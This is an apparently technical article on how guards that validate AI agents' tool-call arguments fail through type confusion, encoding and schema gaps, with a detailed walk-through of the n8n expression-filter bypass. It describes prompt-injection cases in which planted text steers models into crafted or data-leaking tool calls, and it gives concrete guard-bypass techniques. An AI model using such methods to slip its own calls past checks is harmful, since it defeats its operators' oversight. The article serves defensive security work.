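# Type confusion and encoding bypasses in the validation of AI tool-call arguments

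## How a tool-call argument travels and where it is checked

An AI agent is a language model with access to software that can take actions such as opening files, sending messages and changing database records. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with certain arguments, and ordinary programs carry it out. Since the arguments determine which file opens or whose record changes, many systems check them first. A check can follow a sensible rule and still give the wrong result if the value it examined differs in type, spelling or interpretation from the value a later program uses.

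OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application runs code with the call's arguments, the application sends back the output, and the model either replies to the user or makes another call. Any effect on the world happens in the third step, which the application carries out without the model.

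### One call, from the model to the file

Take a tool named `read_report`, which returns the text of one report and has a single argument, `path`. The application declares it to the model roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_report",
  "description": "Return the text of one report",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string", "description": "Path within the reports folder"}
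    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

A user asks for the spring sales figures, and the provider's API returns this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "read_report",
    "arguments": "{\"path\": \"sales/spring.txt\"}"
  }
}
```

The value of `arguments` is a string that contains a second JSON document, with backslashes escaping the quotation marks inside it. Parsing the outer message yields the text `{"path": "sales/spring.txt"}`, and a second parse is needed to get an object with a `path` field. The sample code in OpenAI's guide does the second parse in the application, with `json.loads` in Python or `JSON.parse` in JavaScript. More parsing usually follows. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traced such calls and found parsing or rewriting at nearly every stage.

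The model first produces text, which the provider's API or a local inference server turns into a tool-call object. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz queried ten models and received the raw text from three. For the other seven, the API had already parsed the call or an intermediate router had written it out again, so the researchers could see the values but not the original characters. A logged call may well be a reconstruction of what the model wrote.

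Calls can also arrive in pieces. According to Anthropic, when a Claude model streams a tool call, the call opens with an empty object as a placeholder, and the real input follows as string fragments that the client has to join. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes a faster mode in which the server neither buffers nor validates the fragments, so the joined text may not be valid JSON. Agent frameworks have to store this unfinished input, and Strands Agents' *ToolUseInputDelta* defines a data type for it that holds a partial JSON string. A check that runs when the call opens would inspect only the empty placeholder and approve the call before its arguments arrive.

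The arguments next reach the client SDK (the library an application uses to communicate with the provider) and the agent framework that runs the loop around the model. These components parse the arguments, look up the tool, and often compare the arguments with the tool's declaration. A gateway may also translate between the formats of different providers, and it then has to write the arguments out again as new JSON text. Rewriting usually preserves the values but changes the characters, for example by removing spacing or replacing an escaped letter with a plain one.

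If the tool lives on an MCP server, the arguments change shape once more. A request under the Model Context Protocol carries them as a real object, with no string around it. Leaving out some metadata that each request must also contain, the call becomes:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_report",
    "arguments": {"path": "sales/spring.txt"}
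  }
}
```

So a client that gets its call from OpenAI's API and sends it to an MCP server parses the inner document and serialises the result before the server receives anything.

The two most important components are the guard and the executor. The guard decides whether the call may run, and usually logs its decision. It can be a permission check inside the framework, a policy in the gateway, a filter that looks for confidential data in outgoing calls, or a person who clicks "allow". The executor runs the call. It can be an MCP server, a plain function, or a backend service. It decodes the arguments into its own data structure and often inserts them into something such as a file path, a shell command, or a database query. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz observe that the guard and executor are usually separate programs, and that different teams often maintain them in different languages.

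A guard's position determines which version of the arguments it checks. A guard in the framework checks them before a gateway rewrites them, and one in the gateway checks them afterwards. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and recommends that clients show the inputs to the user before calling the server. This makes the user a guard too, but the confirmation window shows yet another version of the arguments, rendered by a program.

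### Six types, and what a schema declares

JSON has six value types, and the format allows `path` to hold any of them. Each row below is valid JSON for the same argument.

| Type | `path` written as that type |
|---|---|
| String | `"sales/spring.txt"` |
| Number | `7` |
| Boolean | `true` |
| Null | `null` |
| Array | `["sales/spring.txt"]` |
| Object | `{"file": "sales/spring.txt"}` |

The schema in the `parameters` field of the `read_report` declaration (`inputSchema` in MCP) specifies that the arguments form an object with a required string property, `path`. Other schema keywords can restrict a value further.

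A declaration steers the model, but it stops a bad call only where some program checks the call against it. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls adhere to the schema reliably, and OpenAI describes conformity without that mode as "best effort". Even a call that fits the schema may be unwanted, because the types are coarse. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) points out that two arguments can both have the type string while one holds a database query and the other a web address, and that the two need different security checks. The most important limit for `read_report`, that the path should stay within the reports folder, appears only in the English description, which a schema validator doesn't enforce.

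### A value, its encoding and its canonical form

Suppose that the value is a string and that the string is `sales/spring.txt`. The same path has other spellings:

- `s\u0061les/spring.txt`, where a JSON escape stands for the letter a
- `sales%2Fspring.txt`, where percent-encoding, the convention of web addresses, replaces the slash
- `c2FsZXMvc3ByaW5nLnR4dA==`, which is the whole path in Base64

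Each is an encoding, a reversible rewriting of the value in other characters, but they are reversed by different programs. Every JSON parser turns the escape back into an `a` as it reads the string, so any two programs that parse the document will get the same value. JSON parsers don't decode percent-encoding or Base64. They read `sales%2Fspring.txt` as a different string from `sales/spring.txt`, and the two become the same path only if a later program decodes the first. Whether two spellings mean the same thing therefore depends on which programs handle the value later, and whoever writes a check may not know that.

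Even after decoding, different strings can mean the same thing. On a Unix-like system, `sales/./spring.txt` and `sales//spring.txt` lead to the same file as `sales/spring.txt`. Similarly, Unicode can represent é as one code point or as a plain e followed by a combining accent. The remedy in both cases is to reduce all equivalent inputs to a canonical form, a single agreed representation, before comparing them. Without this step, a comparison only tests whether the characters match, while a guard usually needs to test whether the strings are equivalent.

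Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, clients that call a server over HTTP must copy the tool's name into a request header, so that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly" without parsing the JSON body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can also request that individual string, integer or boolean arguments be copied into headers. If the server did this for `read_report`, the path would arrive in both the body and a header of the same request.

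Headers can safely carry only plain ASCII text. Under the Model Context Protocol transport rules, clients convert any other value to Base64 and wrap it in a fixed marker, so the greeting "Hello, 世界" travels as `=?base64?SGVsbG8sIOS4lueVjA==?=`. Clients also encode any plain value that looks like the marker, so that no header has two possible readings. A server that processes the body must decode the header before comparing it with the value in the body, and must refuse the request if the two differ. For integers, the rules recommend a numerical comparison, so `42.0` and `42` count as equal.

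These precautions are needed because components that rely on "different sources of truth" can end up acting on different calls, as the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers explains. The transport rules acknowledge a remaining gap, which is that older versions of the protocol don't require a server to compare the header with the body. A gateway that enforces policy on headers should therefore first confirm that the request uses a version that requires this comparison, and refuse the request if it doesn't.

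### A toy guard and what it takes for granted

Now give `read_report` a guard. The reports folder has a subfolder named `private`, and the guard refuses any path that contains that word:

```python
def allow(arguments_text):
    arguments = json.loads(arguments_text)
    return "private" not in arguments["path"]
```

This is a denylist with one entry. It allows `sales/spring.txt` and refuses `private/salaries.txt`. It also refuses `sales/private-label.txt`, which is only a nuisance. A reviewer who tried a dozen ordinary paths would probably approve it, but the last line is correct only under assumptions that appear nowhere in the code.

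The guard assumes that `path` is a string. Python's `in` looks for a substring when the value on its right is a string, but for a whole matching element when that value is a list. If `private/salaries.txt` arrives inside a one-element array, the guard compares "private" with the complete path, finds no match, and allows the call. An object can also pass, because `in` checks only its keys. An executor that requires a string will reject the array, but one that silently converts the array to text will open the file.

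The guard also assumes that the path spells the word plainly. It parses the JSON first, so a JSON escape can't hide a letter from it, although one could from a cruder guard that searched the raw text. An encoding that `json.loads` leaves in place could still hide the word, and so could a capital P on a file system that ignores letter case.

The check also depends on the executor interpreting the arguments as the guard did. The guard function returns true or false and discards its parsed copy of the arguments, and the executor then parses the original text with its own parser. JSON leaves some choices to the parser, so two parsers can interpret the same text differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz find that much of the research on defending agents rests on the same assumption. The designs check different things, but all depend on the checked call being the call that runs. When the two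 calls differ, the audit log is of little help because it records the arguments as the guard parsed them.

### Why the arguments count as untrusted input

Type confusion and encoding bypasses may seem less worrying when the model is well behaved, since such a model has no obvious reason to put an array where a string belongs or to encode a path unasked.

One way an attacker can control a tool call's arguments is prompt injection. An agent reads outside text, such as web pages, documents and the output of other tools, and the model cannot reliably distinguish material it should work on from instructions it should follow. A sentence planted in a report can therefore lead the model to call a tool of the attacker's choice with arguments the attacker picked. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a mild version in which a document asked the model to copy certain values into its next call. Four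 of six commercial models copied one specially marked value in 99 of 100 trials, and the other two never did. Ananto and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which the attacker writes text in the format of a tool call and asks the model to repeat it word for word. The surrounding framework then treats the repetition as a genuine call and runs it. They reproduced this with six agent frameworks and conclude that a call's conformity to the schema is no evidence that the request deserves trust.

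Models also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave six commercial models a tool with an optional field, five of them omitted the field in all 40 of their calls. The omission is allowed, but a component that fills in default values will then hold different arguments for the same call than one that doesn't. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives an example of a plainer error, a departure date in the past, and recommends that clients pass such validation errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry.

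A guard in front of an arbitrary MCP server can't rely on the server to catch hostile arguments that the guard lets through. Ananto and colleagues tested 3,405 tools on 273 open-source MCP servers with hostile values that fitted the tools' schemas, and verified security bugs in 343 of the tools, about one in ten. The tests passed these values directly to the tools, so they didn't measure how often a model would produce them.

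## n8n's property filter and the array it did not recognise

The toy guard let a forbidden path through when it arrived inside an array. The same thing happened in n8n, an open-source platform for automating work by joining ready-made steps for mail, databases, chat and other services. *n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026) describes n8n as a popular base for AI agents and other applications built on language models. On 4 February 2026 n8n disclosed a critical vulnerability, listed as CVE-2026-25049 in a public catalogue of software flaws, which it had already fixed in versions 1.123.17 and 2.5.2.

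The n8n filter checked workflow expressions, which are JavaScript that someone building a workflow types into a field. These expressions weren't tool arguments, and an attack needed no language model, but a guard for tool calls can contain the same fault. n8n's version fits in a few lines of code.

### What the filter had to stop

Most fields in an n8n workflow can hold either a fixed value or an expression. A typical expression converts an email address from the previous step to lower case. Expressions run on the server, in the same Node.js process as n8n (Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser), so an expression that gained full access to that process could run commands on the machine. Cohen reports that researchers at Pillar Security did this and read the key n8n uses to encrypt stored credentials. On an installation used for AI work, those credentials typically include API keys for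 OpenAI and Anthropic.

n8n had several layers of protection against this. Nguyen, in *CVE-2026-25049*, counts five. One replaces dangerous global objects with empty or reduced ones. JFrog's *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* reproduces the stand-in for Node.js's `process` object, which contains little beyond version numbers and the name of the platform. Another layer searches the raw text of the expression for one forbidden word after a dot. The layer that matters most here parses the expression into a syntax tree, in which each operation is a separate node, and inspects the places where the code reads a property of an object.

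JavaScript has three common ways to read a property:

- `record.title`
- `record["title"]`
- `record[key]`

In the first two, the property name is in the source text, so n8n can check it before anything runs. In the third, the name depends on the value of `key` at runtime, so n8n rewrites the expression to pass the key through a checking function just before the lookup. Both checks use `isSafeObjectProperty`, a small function that compares the name with a denylist of seven names. Those names can lead from an ordinary object to JavaScript's facility for compiling new code, or to the internals of Node.js.

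n8n's *Security Advisory* correctly describes the attacker as an "authenticated user with permission to create or modify workflows". TechRadar's *Critical n8n flaws discovered* instead attributes the danger to unauthenticated users. The mix-up probably comes from webhooks, which are web addresses that start a workflow when a request arrives. Nguyen points out that a workflow's author can leave such an address open to everyone. An attacker with an account and editing rights could plant an expression behind it, and a stranger's request would then trigger the expression.

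### How a one-element array got past the list

*CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n* (Staicu, 2026) traces the bypass to how `isSafeObjectProperty` checks its list of forbidden names. The code below has the same structure, but its only forbidden name is the harmless word "secret".

```js
const forbidden = new Set(["secret"]);

function isSafe(name) {
  return !forbidden.has(name);
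}

const record = { title: "Spring sales", secret: "draft figures" };
const key = ["secret"];

isSafe("secret");   // false, so the filter refuses
isSafe(key);        // true, so the filter allows
record[key];        // "draft figures"
```

A `Set` is a JavaScript collection, and its `has` method reports whether it contains a given value. The method compares values without converting their types. Two strings are equal if they have the same characters, but an array is equal only to the same object in memory. The array in `key` contains the string "secret" but is not equal to it, so `has` returns false and `isSafe` returns true, even though the code will go on to read the `secret` property.

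The lookup on the last line works differently. Property names in JavaScript must be strings or symbols, so JavaScript converts any other value in the brackets to a string first. It converts an array by turning each element into a string and joining the results with commas. An array with one element needs no comma, so `["secret"]` becomes `secret`. The lookup then returns the value the filter was supposed to protect, with no error or warning.

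Few other values have this effect.

| Value in the brackets | Found in the Set? | Property that JavaScript looks up |
|---|---|---|
| `"secret"` | Yes | `secret` |
| `["secret"]` | No | `secret` |
| `[["secret"]]` | No | `secret` |
| `["secret", "title"]` | No | `secret,title` |
| `{"name": "secret"}` | No | `[object Object]` |
| `7` | No | `7` |

Five of the six values pass the filter, but only the two one-element arrays reach the forbidden property. A tester who tried an object, a number and a longer array would get nothing back, and might conclude that values of the wrong type are harmless. A tool-call argument could hold any of the six. In an n8n expression, the attacker can also use JavaScript to create an object with its own method for converting itself to a string. JSON can't express such an object because it has no functions.

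### Why the annotation "string" had no effect

n8n's developers had declared that the filter takes a string. The first line of the function reads:

```ts
export function isSafeObjectProperty(property: string)
```

This is TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations. A compiler checks that the annotations are consistent and then removes them, because JavaScript engines don't use them. In the program n8n ships, the parameter is just `property`, and the function accepts a value of any type.

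The compiler could not have caught the array either, because it checks calls in n8n's own source code, and the array came from an expression that a user wrote after compilation. As Staicu puts it, the annotation correctly recorded the assumption that property names are strings, but nothing enforced it at run time.

Guards for tool calls are exposed to this too. In TypeScript, `JSON.parse` returns a value of type `any`, which switches off type checking for whatever the programmer does with it next. The following line therefore compiles without complaint:

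```ts
const args: { path: string } = JSON.parse(argumentsText);
```

From there on, the compiler and the editor treat `args.path` as a string, even if the text contained an array. The annotation can make matters slightly worse, because it makes a runtime type check look redundant. Python's type hints have the same limitation, because the interpreter doesn't enforce them.

### What the patch changed

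Staicu gives a repaired version of the function, which he presents as what the fix "likely" involves. It first checks the property's runtime type with `typeof property`. If the result is anything other than `string`, the function reports the property as unsafe without consulting the Set, so it rejects any array, whatever the array contains.

Nguyen says explicitly that n8n added type checks at run time and extended the filter to cover another way of reading properties. He lists Staicu's article as a reference, though, so he may only be repeating it on the type checks. n8n's advisory gives the fixed versions but no code. The exact change should be in the two commits in n8n's repository that GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) links to, whose identifiers begin with 7860896 and 936c06c.

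Staicu's version may not be the whole fix. Expressions often use a number in brackets to pick an item from a list, as in `items[i]`, and a function that accepted only strings would reject those numbers too. Presumably n8n's code either makes an exception for numbers or converts keys to strings before this test.

n8n's advisory lists 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.2 as the fixed versions, so an administrator who stopped at 2.4.0 was still running a vulnerable version. Cohen and TechRadar both name 2.4.0 as the repaired release, and Cohen calls it a comprehensive fix. It may well have closed the gaps that Pillar Security reported.

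### Three conditions for type confusion

The bypass in n8n worked because three things were true together, and a type confusion in any other guard depends on the same three.

1. The check gives the wrong answer for a value of another type. In n8n, `has` found no match for an array that contained a forbidden name.
2. The guard passes the value on in its original form. n8n's filter approved the array and let the expression continue with that array.
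3. The consumer coerces the value into the type that the check was written for. JavaScript's property lookup turned the array back into the forbidden string.

The first condition depends partly on the kind of list. If the Set had been an allowlist, `has` would still have returned false for the array, and the filter would have refused it. When exact comparison errs, it tends to miss a match, which gets a value past a denylist but not past an allowlist. But n8n could hardly have used an allowlist, because the property names come from users' data and can't be known in advance. A check that crashes on an array doesn't meet the first condition either, if the surrounding program treats a crash as a refusal.

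A guard can remove the second condition by converting the key to a string once, checking that string, and passing it on in place of the original value. Converting the key only for the comparison is weaker, because the consumer then converts the original again, and a JavaScript object with its own conversion method can return different text each time.

Whether the third condition holds depends on the executor. Python's `open` raises an error if its argument is a list, so a Python executor that passes `path` straight to `open` would fail without opening anything. JavaScript silently converts arrays to strings in many places besides property lookup. For example, joining `reports/` to `["spring.txt"]` with a plus sign produces `reports/spring.txt`. Someone reviewing a guard often can't see whether the executor raises an error or converts the value, and this behaviour may change without notice.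 The first two conditions are therefore the ones to work on, most simply by refusing any value of the wrong type.

### The fixes before and after

CVE-2026-25049 belongs to a series of bypasses of the same expression filter. Most of the others have nothing to do with types.

| Entry | What went wrong | Type confusion? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613 | Ordinary functions exposed the real global object, and the denylist lacked some names | No |
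| CVE-2026-25049, as Staicu describes it | The check misjudged an array | Yes |
| CVE-2026-25049, as other researchers describe it | Other ways of writing a property access avoided the check | No |
| CVE-2026-1470 | The filter ignored one kind of statement | No |
| CVE-2026-65591 | The advisory says only that users could bypass the check on computed names | Unknown |
| CVE-2026-86076 | An expression could replace the checking function | No |

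The first entry dates from 19 December 2025, and n8n fixed the vulnerability in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0, according to OSV (2025), a public vulnerability database. The researcher who found it, writing as fatihhcelik, describes it in *n8n RCE(s)*. In an ordinary JavaScript function, the keyword `this` can refer to the global object, and in n8n it referred to the real global object instead of the reduced copy. n8n then rewrote such function calls so that `this` pointed to a nearly empty object, and added three names to the denylist.

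He then got past the new version by writing a property name in backticks, which JavaScript also accepts as quotation marks. The filter recognised names in ordinary quotes and was meant to send anything more complicated to the run-time check. But it exempted any syntax-tree node whose type ended in "Literal", on the assumption that the filter had already checked the node or that it was harmless. A backtick string has the type `TemplateLiteral`, so the filter skipped it. n8n removed the exemption, and every remaining form of bracket access then went through the run-time check.

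The researcher called this a "Default Deny" policy, then found a way around it. JavaScript's destructuring syntax copies properties into variables without any dot or bracket access. n8n's code inspected destructuring but applied the denylist only when it could work out the property's name, which it couldn't do when the name was in backticks. Nguyen writes that no layer checked destructuring, but the code that fatihhcelik prints shows a partial check, so Nguyen may be describing an earlier version.

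Pillar Security had reported the backtick gap on 21 December, and n8n deployed a fix two days later. By Cohen's account, the researchers bypassed that fix within another day. They used a built-in function that takes the name of the property to set as an ordinary argument. The filter checked property access but not the arguments of function calls.

CVE-2026-25049 covers all these bypasses as well as Staicu's array, which is why descriptions of the vulnerability seem to contradict each other about its cause. n8n refers to "additional exploits" in the plural, and only the array is a case of type confusion.

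The later entries follow a similar pattern. Miggo found that n8n's patch for CVE-2026-1470 added a rule rejecting every `with` statement, an old JavaScript construct that changes where a program looks up its variables. OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026), an advisory of 25 February, again reports additional exploits, in the same words as the advisory from three weeks earlier. In July the security firm Security Joes found an escape through arrow functions, a compact way of writing a function. n8n redirects the free variable names in an expression to its own controlled data, but the code that did this explicitly skipped arrow functions (The Hacker News, 2026). Arrow functions had already appeared in Pillar Security's first report in December, where a different component had overlooked them.

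Of the later entries, CVE-2026-65591 is the closest to the array bypass because it involves the same check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), dated 22 July, places the flaw in the sanitizer for computed members, which checks bracketed property names that exist only at run time. The advisory doesn't explain how the bypass worked, and several of the faults above would fit its description, so calling it type confusion would be a guess. Exploiting it again required permission to create or modify workflows, and n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1.

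CVE-2026-86076 let an attacker replace n8n's run-time check instead of misleading it. n8n had stored the checking function as an ordinary property that other code could overwrite. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076*, an expression could define a class with a field of the same name, which replaced the function and let every forbidden name through. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* describes a related fault, in which an expression replaced the standard function that n8n used to quote text safely. n8n fixed this second fault by saving a private reference to the original function when the program loads, so later replacements have no effect.

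The denylist failed in three ways. Usually the forbidden name never reached it, because the expression used syntax that the filter didn't inspect. The denylist did check the array but wrongly allowed it, and in CVE-2026-86076 the expression removed the check altogether. A longer list of names would have helped only with the first entry in the series, and only partly.

Cohen concludes that rewriting the syntax tree "will always have edge cases", and recommends isolating the running code, for instance in a separate process, so that an expression that escapes the filter can do little damage. The record since February supports him. JavaScript offers many ways to perform the same operation, and an attacker needs only one that the filter misses. SecureLayer7 says CVE-2026-86083 didn't affect n8n's second expression engine, `vm`, and suggests switching to it until an upgrade is possible, but warns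 that this is an incomplete remedy.

This pessimism applies only partly to tool calls. A JSON argument has six possible types and no syntax for computing anything, so a guard that expects `path` to be a string can rule out every other type with a single test. For the same reason, n8n could close the array bypass with a small change, even as gaps in its handling of syntax kept appearing. But some tools take a shell command or a database query as an argument, and that string is itself a program. Even after the guard has confirmed that the argument is a string, a denylist has to handle as many alternative spellings as n8n's did.

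## Schemas and checks that skip values that are not strings

n8n's filter lacked a test for the type of the property name. For a tool call, the usual place for such a test is the schema, where the line `"type": "string"` makes a validator reject an array whatever the array contains. The line is easy to leave out, because other rules seem to imply it. A pattern that describes a file path, for instance, looks as though it demands a string. In JSON Schema it doesn't, and an array passes.

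### Rules that apply only to strings

According to JSON Schema (2022), most of the keywords a schema uses to validate values constrain only one type, and a value of any other type automatically satisfies them. The specification's example is `maxLength`, which limits the length of a string. A number, boolean, null, array or object satisfies it whatever the limit. Test data in Go's MCP code includes a case labelled "ignores non-strings", in which the number 100 passes a maximum length of 2.

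JSON Schema's guide lists four keywords for strings: `minLength`, `maxLength`, `pattern` (a regular expression that the string must match) and `format` (a named kind of text, such as a date or an email address).

The rule is useful when a value may have more than one type, such as a result that is either null or a string of at most 255 characters. A schema can express this by listing both types and setting `maxLength` to 255. If `maxLength` also required a string, null would fail. But someone writing a guard will probably read `"maxLength": 40` as "a string of up to 40 characters", when the keyword only limits the length if the value is a string.

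Suppose that the author of `read_report` wants to limit the tool to text files in the `sales` folder, and writes this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": {
      "pattern": "^sales/[a-z]+\\.txt$",
      "maxLength": 40
    }
  },
  "required": ["path"]
}
```

| Value of `path` | Do the two rules apply? | Result | Result after adding `"type": "string"` |
|---|---|---|---|
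| `"sales/spring.txt"` | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| `"private/salaries.txt"` | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |
| `["private/salaries.txt"]` | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| `{"file": "private/salaries.txt"}` | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| `7` | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| `null` | No | Accepted | Rejected |

The first schema accepts five of the six values, but the validator compares only one of those five with the pattern. The `required` keyword doesn't reject the null, because it only checks that a property named `path` exists.

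The `format` keyword is weaker still. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) makes it an annotation by default, so the validator passes it to the application as information and doesn't test the value. A validator may offer an option to enforce formats, but that option must be off by default. A field with the format `uri` therefore accepts a string that isn't a URI unless someone turns enforcement on. Even with enforcement on, the field accepts the number 7, because the format applies only to strings.

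A `pattern` can also accept the wrong strings. A regular expression in JSON Schema may match any part of a string unless it is anchored with `^` at the start and `$` at the end. Without these anchors, the pattern above would accept `private/sales/spring.txt`. Anchors also behave slightly differently across languages. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so a validator that uses Python's regular expressions would accept an allowed path followed by a newline.

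### Repairing the schema line by line

Suppose that the tool also gains a second argument, `sections`, which lists the parts of the report to return. A tighter schema for both arguments looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^sales/[a-z]+\\.txt$",
      "maxLength": 40
    },
    "sections": {
      "type": "array",
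      "items": {"enum": ["summary", "figures"]}
    }
  },
  "required": ["path"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `type` line under `path` rejects most of the invalid values, as the last column of the table shows. The one under `sections` is just as necessary. `items` applies a schema to each element of an array and skips any other value, so without `"type": "array"` the field would accept any string or object.

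The `items` schema also needs to handle every type. If it contained only a `pattern`, an array inside the array would pass validation, for the same reason that an array passed validation as the value of `path`. The related keyword `prefixItems` gives a separate schema for each position in the array, but elements after the last listed position are unchecked unless `items` covers them.

Unlike `pattern`, `enum` compares the whole value, whatever its type, with a list of permitted values. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for a future version of the standard, defines two values as equal only if they have the same type and content. The array `["figures"]` therefore doesn't equal the string `"figures"`, and `enum` rejects it even if the schema doesn't specify a `type`. This allowlist behaviour would have stopped the array in n8n. `enum` is the safest of these keywords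 when the permitted values are few and known in advance.

The last line, `"additionalProperties": false`, rejects any argument that the schema doesn't name. Omitting the keyword has the same effect as setting it to an empty schema, which accepts everything. The keyword applies only to the object whose schema contains it, so an argument that is itself an object needs the line in its own schema.

Some validators can warn about a missing `type`. *JSON Schema*, in the documentation for the JavaScript validator Ajv, describes a "strict types" mode, introduced in version 7, that requires a `type` wherever a schema uses a keyword specific to one type. This mode would have flagged the first schema above before the validator checked any values.

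### Checks that read only the top level

Guards written as ordinary code can skip values in the same way. Here is a version of the toy guard that looks at every argument instead of only `path`:

```python
def allow(arguments):
    for value in arguments.values():
        if isinstance(value, str) and "private" in value:
            return False
    return True
```

The `isinstance` test keeps the search for "private" from raising an error when an argument is a number. But it also exempts arrays and objects, so the guard blocks `{"path": "private/salaries.txt"}` and allows `{"options": {"path": "private/salaries.txt"}}`. If the tool takes its path from `options`, the guard never checks that path.

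The same exemption appears in *Argument Validation*, part of the documentation for ai-tool-guard, a TypeScript library that checks tool calls. It includes a sample guard that compares the domain of a web address with an approved list. The guard's first line returns `null` if the value isn't a string, and in this library `null` means that the value passes. The library's ready-made `regexGuard` instead fails every value that isn't a string. A developer who copies the sample will let such values through unless they change its first line to return an error message.

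The library reaches nested values through dotted names such as `config.region`. If `config` is null or isn't an object, the lookup stops and the guard receives `undefined`, which most of the built-in guards pass because the field might be optional. This makes sense when the field is absent, but it is less safe when `config` arrives as a string containing JSON, because a later program may parse the string into an object that has a `region`.

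A guard can instead recursively visit each element of every array and object in the arguments. ai-tool-guard's *Guards* describes a prompt injection detector that joins all the string values into one text and searches it. A recursive search finds forbidden text wherever it is, as long as the text is in plain form. It should also cover property names, since these are strings that a tool may use. It is poorly suited to rules about particular arguments, because a word that is forbidden in `path` may be acceptable in a message body. For those rules, a schema that describes every level and closes each object is more precise.

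### Fields that the schema does not declare

Some guards check the right arguments thoroughly but ignore the others. A guard might confirm that `path` is a string that points inside the `sales` folder, then forward a call that also contains `output`, a field it has no rule for. Whether this is a problem depends on what later code does with `output`.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz demonstrated an attack on this gap using a tool that runs small analysis jobs by assembling a shell command from its arguments. Their guard validated the call against the schema and rejected shell control characters in the one field it was written to check. The researchers put a harmless shell command in an undeclared field. The validator accepted it because the schema allowed undeclared fields, the guard logged the call as an approved query, and a forwarding layer passed all the fields to the tool, which ran the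 extra command. The researchers wrote the forwarding layer themselves, but it copied behaviour they had found in the source code of real gateways.

The attack needs such a layer because the official MCP SDKs drop undeclared fields before the tool function runs. Model Context Protocol's *func_metadata* documents how the Python SDK does this. The SDK builds a data model from the function's parameters, validates the arguments against it, and passes on only the fields in the model, dropping any others without an error.

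Dropping undeclared fields doesn't help when the executor's schema declares the field. In another of the researchers' attacks, a malicious server offered a file-reading tool under its usual name, with the official schema plus a required `encoding` field. A shared note contained an instruction to put the name of the user's workstation in that field. The guard still used the official schema, which allowed extra fields, so it checked `path`, approved the call and left `encoding` out of its log. The workstation name reached the malicious server in 29 of 30 trials across three models, and in 23 of 30 when the request didn't include an instruction to follow the note exactly. When the researchers closed the approved schema with `additionalProperties`, the guard denied all 207 recorded calls that carried an added field, including calls to a set of customer-service tools.

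A survey in the same paper suggests that few developers write schemas that reject undeclared fields. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools from the 100 most-used servers in Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers, and from six official reference servers. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level. This result applies to the schemas as the registry serves them, which may differ slightly from what each server sends to its clients.

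One likely reason is that many tool authors never write a schema by hand. The Python SDK generates one from the type annotations on the tool's function, such as `a: int, b: int`, and Model Context Protocol advertises this as a convenience. An author who writes `path: str` gets the `type` line automatically, which is a real advantage over a hand-written schema that omits it. But the annotation doesn't specify the permitted folder or limit other fields, so the author has to add those limits deliberately.

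The survey also looked for schemas that different components would apply differently. After removing duplicates, the researchers checked each of the 4,693 remaining schemas with two validators under two versions of JSON Schema. They also compared a call that omitted optional fields with the same call after a program had filled in the default values. For 558 schemas (11.9%), from 64 of the 106 servers, the components ended up with different arguments or produced different validation results.

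Default values account for 541 of the 558. A schema can give an optional field a `default`, but this is another annotation that validators don't have to act on. Suppose `read_report` has an optional field `include_drafts` with the default `true`. A guard that refuses calls in which `include_drafts` is true would approve a call without the field, and an executor that fills in defaults would then return the drafts. This can happen without an attacker, because models often leave out optional fields.

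For the other 17 schemas, some validators accepted the schema itself and others rejected it. Some keywords differ between versions of JSON Schema. For example, older versions allow `items` to hold a list of schemas, one per array position, while the current version uses `prefixItems` for this. When the researchers tested a schema with the old form, validators for the older version accepted the schema and rejected the arguments, while validators for the newer version rejected the schema. A schema can avoid this problem by naming its version, but the schemas of 99.8% of the surveyed tools didn't.

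### SDKs that convert values after the check

So far the value has stayed the same between the guard and the executor. Some SDKs also change it on the way, to repair mistakes that models often make. The Python SDK for MCP does this in a function called `pre_parse_json`, which runs before the SDK validates the arguments. In condensed form, it treats each argument like this:

```python
if isinstance(value, str) and declared_type is not str:
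    try:
        parsed = json.loads(value)
    except ValueError:
        parsed = value
    if not isinstance(parsed, (str, int, float)):
        value = parsed
```

If an argument arrives as a string but the tool's function declares another type, the SDK tries to parse the string as JSON. It replaces the string with the result if that result is an array, an object or null. It keeps the original if the result is another string or a number, so that text such as `"hello"` doesn't lose its quotation marks.

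According to a comment in the code, the reason is that clients sometimes send a list as a string containing the list's text. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, "seems incapable of NOT doing this", and it tends to send objects as strings too.

The function leaves a number in quotation marks, such as "5", unchanged, and Pydantic, the validation library that runs next, converts it to a number if the tool takes an integer. The SDK's test file, which Glama reproduces, contains a call with "5" in an integer field and with lists and objects written as JSON text. The test passes only if the call succeeds.

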